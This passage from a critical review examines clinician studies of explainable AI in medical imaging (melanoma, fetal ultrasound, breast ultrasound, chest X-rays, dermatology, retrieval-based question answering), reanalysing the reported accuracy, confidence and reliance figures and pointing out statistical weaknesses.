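Dermatologists may disagree with an explanation even when it uses their vocabulary. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between the model's criteria and those readers chose for the same lesion, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If each side names two criteria and they share one, the score is 0.5. The average was 0.27, compared with only 0.28 between two readers. This mostly shows that dermatologists themselves give very different reasons, though the researchers call it strong alignment.

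Between July and December 2022, 116 clinicians completed all three rounds. All but one were dermatologists or dermatology residents. Each judged 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, plus one repeated image. The rounds were at least two weeks apart and used the same images in the same order, but the clinicians weren't told this. The first round took up to 30 minutes, compared with 10 to 12 for the second, because they also had to select criteria and mark regions in the first.

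| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1–10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised readers' accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which was not significant (P = 0.34) and amounts to roughly one more correct diagnosis for every eight readers. With the explanation, 52 readers improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. The model scored 81% on its test images, so the readers didn't reach complementarity in either round.

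The journal abstract leaves out the accuracy result, which Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) had included in the abstract of their preprint of the same title. The preprint describes the increase in accuracy as numerical but not significant.

There were only two possible diagnoses, so readers who agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis were also wrong. Readers' accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong therefore fell from 37% to about 32% when they saw explanations. This drop could be due to chance, but explanations that warned readers of the AI's errors should have raised their accuracy. If the AI was right on 81% of the images, the overall figures imply that agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from about 80% to 82%. Readers seem to have followed the AI slightly more often whether it was right or wrong.

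### A small rise in confidence

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased readers' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% compared with plain AI advice. But the average rating rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8, or 3.5%. The larger figure is probably an average of the percentage changes in individual ratings, which is biased upwards. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the mean is still 6. The reported 17.52% increase in trust is also only about 3.5% when calculated from the average ratings.

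The note on the strength of the evidence gave readers a chance to adjust their confidence to the model's. On a ten-point scale, their confidence averaged 7.82 when the model was sure and 7.69 when it wasn't. The difference is just significant (P = 0.039), in a test that treats all 1,714 ratings as independent even though each reader gave about 15. About half of the difference was already present in the previous round, before readers had any information about the model's certainty (7.54 and 7.47), presumably because images that are hard for the model are a little harder for people too. Telling readers how sure the model was therefore widened the gap by only about 0.06 points.

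A drop in confidence of an eighth of a point is far too small to count as useful calibration, because a reader who took the model's uncertainty seriously would lower her confidence much more. The comparison also leaves out correctness, so it doesn't show whether readers were more confident when they were right. Their trust in the AI's diagnosis was nearly the same when the model was certain (6.95) as when it was uncertain (6.96).

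Trust depended much more on whether readers agreed with the AI than on explanations. Across both AI rounds, trust in its diagnosis was 7.55 when readers agreed with it and 4.80 when they didn't, a gap more than ten times the effect of explanations. For melanoma, readers also trusted the AI somewhat more when its criteria matched their own (a correlation of 0.23).

For harmless moles, this correlation was slightly negative. The model's most common reason for diagnosing a mole was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. The dermatologists who labelled the training images knew the diagnosis, and one of them had chosen this term for most moles. It is hardly a reason, since it restates the diagnosis and means that the lesion looks malignant.

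More experienced readers gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Readers who rarely used a dermatoscope lost the most accuracy, but they had also been the most accurate group in the previous round, so some of their decline may be the chance variation that Yu and colleagues warned about.

### The eye-tracking study

The same research group later reported a gain in accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2023 and June 2024, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. They first saw the AI's diagnoses without explanations, then diagnosed the same images with explanations at least two weeks later.

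Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). This 2.8-point gain amounts to less than half an extra correct image per dermatologist. The gain was 3.2 points among the 51 dermatologists whose eye movements were recorded by webcam and 2.3 points among the 25 who wore a dedicated eye tracker, though the latter was not significant on its own. Overall, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

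The gain in the title is the difference between a first look at the images without explanations and a second look with them, as there was no unaided round. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first look could have influenced the second, but they point to research in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. That makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered their earlier answers, but they may still have become more practised at the task or more used to the AI. With a gain this small, even a little practice matters.

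Some of the readers' improvement may also have come simply from following the AI more often, since the model scored 86.5% on its test images. In the readings with usable gaze data, they agreed with it 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them.

In the gaze data, the number of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) serves as a measure of effort. Dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed with the plain AI diagnosis and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. They evidently looked harder at images when they disagreed with the AI, though difficult lesions may cause both the disagreement and the extra fixations.

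Explanations added about 2.5 fixations per image. Fixations lasted 0.31 seconds on average, so this is less than a second of extra looking, and some of it was presumably spent reading the text. When the AI was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rounds. If the explanations had made wrong diagnoses look suspicious, one might expect the dermatologists to have studied those images for longer.

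Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found a significant gain when the earlier one didn't:

- The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, while the earlier readers also rated their confidence and trust.
- The model was more accurate (86.5% compared with 81%).
- It displayed only its most confident explanation, which was less confusing and more likely to be correct.

All of these are plausible, but the two results may not conflict. Judging by the reported P-values, the difference between gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points could easily be due to chance. A true gain of about two points would fit both studies, and so would a smaller gain plus some improvement from practice. The link with experience didn't reappear (a correlation of −0.08), although this time the researchers measured experience in years instead of use of dermoscopy.

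### Sonographers and gestational age

Angus Nicolson, who had tested TCAV on melanoma images, later studied a different kind of explanation with clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate how many weeks pregnant a woman was from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and use a growth chart, but the participants had to judge by eye, which none of them had been trained to do.

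The model is a prototype network. It compares parts of the image with parts of training images and uses the similarities to produce its estimate, which is a range of about two weeks. The explanation showed the most important comparisons, with the matching regions highlighted. This resembles case retrieval combined with a heat map, except that the model uses the retrieved images to reach its answer.

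Everyone judged 65 images in each of three rounds, with at least 24 hours between rounds. That gap is much shorter than in the melanoma studies, so participants may have remembered more from earlier rounds.

| | Alone | With model's estimate | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
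| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimates reduced the participants' error by a third. Adding explanations reduced it by a further 1.4 days, but this change was not significant (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues compared the rounds as if different people had taken part in each, which makes a real difference harder to detect. However, a paired test on the ten individual changes they published is not significant either (p ≈ 0.35). The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so the participants would have done better to copy it.

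The study counted reliance as appropriate if participants moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own unaided one, or didn't move towards it when it was further away. This avoids having to decide how close an estimate must be to count as right. But the model was so much better than the participants that someone who always moved towards its estimates would probably score well without judging any of them. Neither this measure nor trust changed significantly between the last two rounds. Most answers to the trust questions shifted towards less trust. Over the whole study, participants' comfort with the idea of using such a model in their own practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5.

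Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six participants became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98% and improved by 7.1 days. Another went from 97% to 69% and got worse by 4.4 days. This participant reported that the explanations made them lose interest in the algorithm's opinion, to the point of not revealing its predictions. For these two, the explanations seem to have affected accuracy mainly by changing how often they followed a model that was more accurate than they were.

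Some of the changes have a less clear cause. A third participant also improved by 7.1 days but still agreed with the model on only 37% of images, so practice may have contributed. Two others agreed with the model on every image in both rounds, yet their errors still changed by 1.1 and 0.4 days.

Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). This is more encouraging than most findings on self-reported usefulness, but participants rated helpfulness after the last round. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI didn't predict who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use them to decide who should see explanations.

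Confidence rose slightly but significantly in the last round (p = 0.014). Participants who found the explanations helpful gave more confidence ratings of both 2 and 4 and fewer of 3. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these participants were using the explanations to calibrate their confidence. That would require the estimates they rated 4 to be more accurate than those they rated 2, which can't be determined from the spread of ratings. The researchers think the other participants may have become more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

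### More detail about breast tumours

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, divided the explanation into several steps. Their 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. After an unaided round came four rounds with a neural network that was right about 81% of the time. Each round had ten images and added more information:

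| Information from the AI | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 73.6% |
| Plus a probability for each diagnosis | 74.1% |
| Plus the tumour's estimated location | 66.3% |
| Plus areas of high and low confidence in the location | 66.8% |

Accuracy was significantly higher in every AI round than in the unaided round, but it dropped by about seven points once the display included the tumour's location. Stated trust didn't differ significantly between the AI rounds. Compared with when they saw only a diagnosis, clinicians in the last AI round took longer, agreed with the AI less and found it harder to understand.

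The location may have misled or distracted them. But a seven-point difference is less than one image in ten. Fatigue could also have contributed, because the order of the rounds was fixed. If the rounds used different images, the later images may have been harder.

The gain over the unaided round is also hard to interpret. In the AI rounds, clinicians rated how much they agreed with the AI's diagnosis. If they agreed, the researchers counted that diagnosis as theirs, and only clinicians who disagreed had to choose one themselves. This format may favour the AI's answer, which could raise measured accuracy because the AI was mostly right.

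*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) analyses how clinicians responded to the probabilities. The number of clinicians, their average age and their trust ratings in the first AI round exactly match those in the earlier paper, so it appears to report the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The researchers classed a prediction as confident if the AI gave it a probability of at least 90%. They compared clinicians' responses to confident and less confident predictions with the round that showed no probabilities. When the displayed confidence was low, clinicians trusted the AI less (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agreed with it less and took longer. High confidence had no significant effect on trust, agreement or time. Trusting the AI less when its confidence is low is a change in the right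 direction, but clinicians may also be more hesitant about ambiguous images when they see no probability.

Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high displayed confidence led to over-reliance and reduced accuracy, but they report a 1.5-point drop for high confidence as significant (p = 0.020) and an 8.7-point drop for low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). These numbers look wrong, because the larger drop should have the smaller p-value when the comparisons are so similar. Either the p-values or the drops have probably been switched.

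If the p-values were switched, accuracy fell when the AI was unsure, perhaps just because those cases were harder. If the drops were switched, accuracy fell by almost nine points when the AI was confident, possibly because of over-reliance. To establish over-reliance, the researchers would still need to show that clinicians followed confident predictions more often when those predictions were wrong.

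The same paper reports that stress was significantly higher when the tumour's location first appeared than with the diagnosis alone, but mental demand didn't change significantly.

### Where the gains come from

In the two studies with figures for all three rounds, the AI's prediction accounted for about 85% of the improvement. It contributed 6.1 of the 7.0 points that the melanoma readers gained in 2022, and 7.8 of the 9.2 days by which the sonographers' error fell. Practice could have inflated this first step as well. But the sonographers' estimates fell within the model's range twice as often once they could see it, which practice alone is unlikely to explain.

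The breast cancer experiment also fits this pattern, because accuracy was higher with the AI's diagnosis and no type of added detail improved it significantly. The eye-tracking study can't test the pattern, because nobody diagnosed without AI. That study is also the only one of these experiments in which accuracy rose significantly with explanations.

There is less evidence that explanations affect confidence more reliably than accuracy. Only the 2022 melanoma study and the sonographer study measured clinicians' confidence in both AI rounds. Confidence rose significantly in both studies while accuracy didn't, but the increase was only about 0.3 points out of 10 in the melanoma study and 0.06 out of 5 in the sonographer study. In both, the explanation came in the third round, when clinicians may have been more confident anyway.

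A significant change is also easier to detect in confidence than in accuracy. Chanda and colleagues tested confidence on 1,714 ratings, but tested accuracy on one score for each of 116 readers. A single image changed a reader's score by about seven points. An explanation could therefore have improved confidence and accuracy by similarly small amounts and produced a significant result only for confidence.

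## Randomised comparisons of explanation types

Random assignment removes the problem of a fixed order because practice and fatigue affect every type of output about equally. Two experiments with physicians used it to compare explanations, one on chest X-rays and one on skin conditions. Both compared an AI diagnosis alone with the same diagnosis plus a heat map or example images, and the skin experiment also tested written reasons. Neither tested TCAV or other concept scores, so they don't show whether such scores help clinicians.

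### Example X-rays for checking a diagnosis

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a display meant to make doctors check the AI's diagnosis themselves. If the AI diagnoses a collapsed lung, for example, the doctor sees that diagnosis and the patient's X-ray alongside four other X-rays that physicians have labelled as collapsed lungs. She then has to judge whether her patient's X-ray resembles them. The two "factors" are the AI's retrieval of suitable images and the doctor's judgment that they match.

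This is simpler than the case retrieval in SMILY, because the system picks the examples by their label, not by their similarity to the patient's image. So all four examples have the diagnosis the AI predicted. The doctor can notice that her patient's X-ray looks different from them, but she can't find out whether the most similar past cases had another disease.

The 69 participants were 25 radiologists and 44 physicians from fields such as emergency medicine and surgery. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays by choosing from 14 options. They saw three X-rays without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with an optional heat map and three with the examples, and chance decided which X-ray came with which display. The AI was a neural network from 2017. The researchers picked images so that it was right on two thirds of them, which gives the weights for the last column here:

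| Display | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The accuracy of about 70% that Solomon and colleagues describe as the highest overall covers only the cases in which the AI was right. In those cases, doctors who saw the examples were five points more accurate than doctors who saw only the diagnosis, a difference of about seven answers out of 138. The margin of error on each figure is about 12 points, and the paper gives no significance test for the difference. With every display, doctors were less accurate overall than the AI, which was right 67% of the time.

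Wrong advice doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy, which was 24% without AI and 25% to 27% with it on the images that the AI got wrong. The researchers conclude that doctors fall back on their own expertise when the AI is wrong, but also that doctors trust the AI too much, because accuracy was so much lower when its diagnosis was wrong. This second argument is weak, since doctors who saw no AI output were also 21 points less accurate on those images, presumably because the images were harder.

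### Radiologists and unsure doctors

The paper's abstract reports particular improvements "when clinicians are radiologists and have low confidence". This phrase combines two separate results, though it sounds like it describes a single group.

When the AI was right, radiologists were right in about 65% of cases with the examples, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the heat map. The 25 radiologists made only about 50 such diagnoses with each display, so the advantage of the examples over the diagnosis alone is only two or three correct answers. Solomon and colleagues also cite a conflicting result from Gaube and colleagues, who found in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) that physicians who weren't radiologists benefited most from AI advice. Yu and colleagues, with more radiologists and more cases, couldn't predict from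 specialty who would benefit.

The difference looks larger among low-confidence diagnoses: about 30% were right with the examples, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the heat map. Solomon and colleagues suggest that the examples help unsure doctors remember what a disease looks like. But the doctors rated their confidence after seeing the examples, so this group includes only those who were still unsure. If the examples reassured some doctors and not others, the low-confidence groups for the different displays aren't comparable.

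It also isn't clear that this result is good for confidence calibration. Doubt is most useful to a doctor if the diagnoses she doubts are usually wrong, but average confidence hardly differed between the displays, or between right and wrong AI diagnoses.

### Four kinds of output for skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 153 primary care physicians in the summer of 2024, described in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The preprint contains the detailed results. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an article about the published version in the trade publication Digital Health Insights,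 repeats the preprint's main figures.

Chance assigned each physician to one of four outputs for all 12 images:

- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence
- the diagnosis with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the diagnosis with three similar images of the same condition
- the diagnosis with written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images

The physicians were also randomly assigned to work human-first or AI-first. The AI-first group reconsidered each answer with the AI output hidden, so both groups diagnosed every image twice.

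The task was hard. Physicians saw a photograph without patient history and typed up to three diagnoses. Most images showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer.

The main AI model, a DenseNet-121 network, had a balanced accuracy of only 48% on the four main conditions in its own tests. For the experiment, Xu and colleagues selected images so that its advice was right about 79% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how physicians respond to a much better model than the one the researchers built. This matters because, in an earlier study they cite by Groh and colleagues, a tool with 47% accuracy widened the gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin, while a tool with 84% accuracy narrowed it.

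### Gains in accuracy

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and AI raised this by 21.5 points on average. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers in 16.1% of cases without AI, and this rose by 43.5 points. The gains for each output, after adjustment for differences between the physicians, were:

| Output | Gain in top-1 accuracy (95% interval) | Gain in top-3 accuracy |
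|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | 25.8 points (16.8 to 34.9) | 45.0 points |
| Heat map | 21.6 points (12.7 to 30.5) | 48.8 points |
| Similar images | 21.0 points (11.2 to 30.7) | 43.8 points |
| Written reasons | 17.7 points (9.0 to 26.4) | 36.9 points |

The plain diagnosis produced the largest gain in top-1 accuracy, and the written reasons produced the smallest, 8.1 points lower. That difference isn't significant (interval −20.7 to +4.4 points). Only human-first physicians gave an unaided diagnosis, so each row probably depends on about 20 to 25 people. That is enough people to show that AI advice helped, but far too few to rank the explanations.

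The findings on similar images don't contradict Solomon and colleagues' result either. Over all cases, example X-rays did about three points better than the plain diagnosis in one experiment, and similar skin images did about five points worse in the other. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

The physicians seem to have often added the AI's diagnosis to their list without ranking it first. With AI, they put the correct diagnosis second or third in about 27% of cases, compared with 5% without it. Their first answer was right in only 33% of cases with AI, although they could have reached about 79% by copying it. Judged by the first answer, this is severe under-reliance, but it may be less harmful in a clinic, where a physician can order a test for the second disease on her list.

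The results also don't suggest that the written reasons helped physicians spot wrong advice. When the AI was right, physicians who saw the reasons gained 10 points less than those who saw the plain diagnosis (p = 0.105). When it was wrong, the two groups differed by only 2.8 points (p = 0.65). If the reasons made physicians more cautious at all, they seem to have done so when the AI was right.

One comparison between explanations was significant. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of each explanation, and when the AI was right, physicians did 60 points better with highly rated heat maps than with highly rated written reasons. An effect more than twice the average benefit of AI is hard to believe, and a handful of unusual images could have produced it. The preprint's discussion of heat map quality also contradicts its table on whether physicians did better with good heat maps or with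 similar images.

### Explanations that always agreed with the AI

In this experiment, the network made the diagnoses and GPT-4V explained them. GPT-4V received the image and the network's diagnosis, and was instructed to give the reasons for that diagnosis in a few bullet points. The instruction didn't include an option to say that the diagnosis looked wrong. The written reasons were therefore arguments for the network's conclusion, and they contained no information about how the network had reached it.

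In one example from a parallel experiment with lay people, the network classified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported this by pointing out that the two halves of the mole didn't match. The observation was reasonable, since some harmless moles are asymmetrical too, but it made a wrong diagnosis look well founded. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V's tone more confident.

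The similar images had the same limitation. The system searched only among images with the predicted diagnosis, so doctors could never see when the closest matches had a different diagnosis. The examples in Solomon and colleagues' experiment also always matched the AI's diagnosis. Neither experiment therefore tested whether conflicting diagnoses among the nearest cases would alert doctors to a possible AI mistake.

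Much stronger models than GPT-4V are now available. A newer model might describe skin more accurately, but as long as its task is to justify a given diagnosis, better descriptions could make wrong diagnoses more convincing. Letting the language model disagree with the network would be more useful than upgrading it, and would need its own experiment.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by at most about two points with every type of output, and none of these changes was significant. Columbia DBMI similarly reports that physicians' accuracy "held steady" when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

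But the physicians made very few correct initial diagnoses that wrong advice could overturn. Each saw two or three images with wrong advice. If 25 human-first physicians saw a given type of output, they made about 60 diagnoses with wrong advice. At 11.5% accuracy, about seven of these would have been right before the advice, and probably fewer, since the AI tends to make errors on harder images. Even if wrong advice had overturned a third of those seven, accuracy on these images would have fallen by only about four points.

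Accuracy also can't show whether a physician swapped one wrong diagnosis for another. Suppose she mistakes the rash of Lyme disease for ringworm, then adopts the AI's incorrect suggestion of pityriasis rosea. She may now treat the patient differently, but her accuracy hasn't changed. By the older definition, this is over-reliance. To measure it, researchers would have to count how often physicians wrote down the AI's wrong diagnosis.

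The 623 lay people only had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and they were right about 70% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much further. It lowered it by 14.6 points with the plain diagnosis and by 21.1 points with written reasons. Right advice raised it by 8.6 and 13.4 points. Written reasons made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. By these figures, written reasons would raise average accuracy more than a plain diagnosis if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

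The physicians and lay people did very different tasks, so the contrast between a 21-point loss and no loss isn't good evidence that the physicians are better at spotting bad advice, though they may well be.

### What the medical students add

Xu and colleagues recognized this problem and also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for experience, knowledge of skin disease and other traits, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

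This shows that the difference between physicians and less trained people isn't due only to lay people having an easier task. But the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignores the AI completely and is right in 11.5% of cases has about a 74% chance of getting none of the two or three images with wrong advice right, so she would probably count as deferential although she never deferred. If she were right in only 8% of cases, the chance would be 81%. A small difference in unaided accuracy between students and physicians could therefore produce the whole gap, and the adjustment didn't include unaided accuracy.

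The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a university news article, Xu said that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. That may be true, but the measure would show this pattern either way, because it labels people deferential partly for getting hard cases wrong.

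The preprint's figures don't show resilience rising steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI says it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The share of participants who were deferential was 16 percentage points lower in the group with 10 to 20 years of experience than in the group with one to three years. It was not significantly lower in the groups with five to 10 years or more than 20 years.

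Earlier research doesn't settle whether experts make better use of AI. Xu and colleagues cite *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), by Tschandl and colleagues, both for the view that they do and for the view that expertise makes little difference.

### Confidence and correctness

The physicians' confidence rose by 3.5 points out of 100 with written reasons, 2.8 with heat maps, 2.4 with similar images and 1.8 with the plain diagnosis. Only the increases with written reasons and heat maps were significant, and the differences between the outputs were not, so this is little evidence that written reasons raise confidence more than a plain diagnosis does.

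The most favourable result for written reasons is that physicians' confidence more closely matched their correctness. The correlation between the two was 0.49 among physicians who saw written reasons and 0.08 among physicians without AI, a difference reported as significant (p = 0.018). Digital Health Insights interprets this as physicians having a better sense of when to be confident and when to be cautious.

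A correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of 0.010 implies about 26 data points. If each diagnosis had been a separate point, there would have been hundreds, so each point is probably one physician's average. The correlation would then show that more confident physicians were also more accurate. It wouldn't show that any physician was more confident about her correct diagnoses than about her wrong ones, which is what she needs to decide when to follow the AI.

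The comparison with unaided physicians also can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the diagnosis that came with them. Xu and colleagues did compare written reasons with the other outputs in the cases where the AI was wrong, and found that confidence matched accuracy better with written reasons (p = 0.010). But each physician saw only two or three such cases and usually got all of them wrong, so a few lucky answers could strongly affect the result.

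Written reasons had the opposite effect on lay people. When the AI was wrong, their confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well with reasons than with the other outputs. In the MIT article, Xu says that the same explanation "can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The evidence that it misled beginners is fairly good, but the evidence that it helped experts consists mainly of these correlations, since physicians were no more accurate with reasons than without.

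### Human-first and AI-first

AI-first physicians did much better in the first round because the human-first group hadn't seen any advice yet. By the end of the second round, the two physician groups' accuracy differed by only two points (p = 0.57), and the lay groups' by half a point. AI-first had done better in the clinical study that Jackson and colleagues found, but this larger experiment showed no sign that either order was better.

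Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend human-first, because they think seeing the AI's answer first makes people more deferential. With written reasons, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher in the AI-first group. The physicians were randomly assigned to the two orders, so differences in skill are less of a problem here than in the comparison with students. But after adjustment the difference was 12 points (p = 0.15), and with the plain diagnosis there was practically no difference. Xu and colleagues call their findings on order "clear evidence" for human-first, which is too strong a claim for the physician results.

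The evidence is somewhat stronger for lay people, whose deferential share was seven to ten percentage points higher with AI-first for all four outputs. None of these differences was significant by itself.

A more practical argument for human-first is that it didn't reduce final accuracy in this experiment, and a hospital could use the recorded first answers to find out how often its physicians abandon a correct diagnosis.

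## Experiments with wrong AI advice and displayed confidence

In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, physicians made too few correct diagnoses on their own for wrong advice to do measurable harm. A better test would use a task that clinicians can often do alone and an AI that makes enough mistakes to study. *Inequity in imaging*, a 2025 statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions on mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. It is harder to determine whether anything displayed with the advice, such as reasons, sources or a confidence score, protects clinicians from its errors.

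### Written reasons and heat maps on chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The X-rays came in four randomly ordered blocks of 20: one with the suggestion alone, one with a Grad-CAM heat map added, one with written reasons added and one with both added. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right on 70% of them. They told participants that each block used a different AI model, but the same DenseNet classifier made all the suggestions.

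Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with written reasons alone than with reasons and a heat map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. They also agreed with the AI more often with written reasons (67.3%, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays). Written reasons therefore seem to have persuaded these trained readers much as they persuaded the lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

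The text generator received the AI's finding and produced an explanation for it. It had been trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so even its explanations of wrong findings were worded like a radiologist's.

Participants nevertheless liked written reasons best. About 78% ranked the model with written reasons first or second out of four, while the model with heat maps had the worst average rank. They also thought the heat-map model was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although both were equally accurate. Written reasons would have scored best on a trust questionnaire, even though participants did worst with them when the advice was wrong.

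Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the middle of these ratings and gave each combination a name:

| | More accurate explanation | Less accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Convincing | Confusing |
| **AI wrong** | Misleading | Revealing |

Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. In these convincing and revealing cases, showing both written reasons and a heat map raised accuracy compared with the suggestion alone, though the paper reports the gain as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another. In the other two kinds of case, showing both lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, which was just short of significant. When the written reasons were fairly accurate but the AI's finding was wrong, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than without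 an explanation.

An AI can give accurate reasons for a wrong finding, as happened with the asymmetrical mole in Xu and colleagues' experiment. On an X-ray, it might correctly describe a hazy patch in the lung but mistake fluid from a failing heart for pneumonia.

By these figures, showing both explanations would help overall if their quality matched that of the advice in more than about half of cases. That may well happen in practice, because wrong advice usually came with worse explanations, and the researchers deliberately selected X-rays to represent all levels of quality. But many of the comparisons were only just significant, and the study had no condition without AI, so it can't show how much the wrong advice itself reduced accuracy. The combined display also took longer, about 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 for the suggestion alone.

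### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

Language models can also cite sources, which a physician can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using a system called CORA. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model answer from the passages it finds. The experiment used Llama-4 Scout, which hospitals can run on their own computers.

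Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without CORA. They next saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The published counts also show that physicians' accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when CORA was right and fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, more often than the physicians were with its help, so they didn't achieve complementarity. In six of the 23 harmful changes, CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer, so wrong advice can't explain those six.

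The physicians' opinion of the sources was closely linked to what they did when only one side was right:

| Physician's judgment of the sources | Switched when only CORA was right | Kept own answer when only the physician was right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues consider the 35% a safety risk because physicians abandoned correct answers when the sources seemed supportive. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is right. For example, a guideline may confirm that a cream treats rosacea, but not that it is the best choice for the patient in the question.

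But physicians were sensible to give weight to sources that seemed to support CORA. In the 144 cases where they saw support and either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121. Switching to CORA's answer gained them 93 correct answers and lost them 15. They lost more by rejecting CORA's advice than by following it, missing 61 chances to correct an answer and giving up 17 right answers for CORA's wrong ones. Even when no source seemed to support CORA, it was right in 50 of the 75 cases where only one of the two was right.

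The experiment doesn't show that the sources caused these decisions. Physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer plausible may have been more willing to see support for it. The 35% figure also comes from only 23 decisions. No group saw the answers without sources, and no group had only a second chance to think, so the answers alone or the extra thinking could account for part of the gain in accuracy.

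The questions also favoured CORA, because the researchers used only those for which the system classified its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. In ordinary use, it would more often have to answer from weak sources. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes (GPT-5 scored 93.0% with the same search system on the full set of eligible questions), but a physician would still have to recognise the rest.

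### The cost of ignoring correct advice

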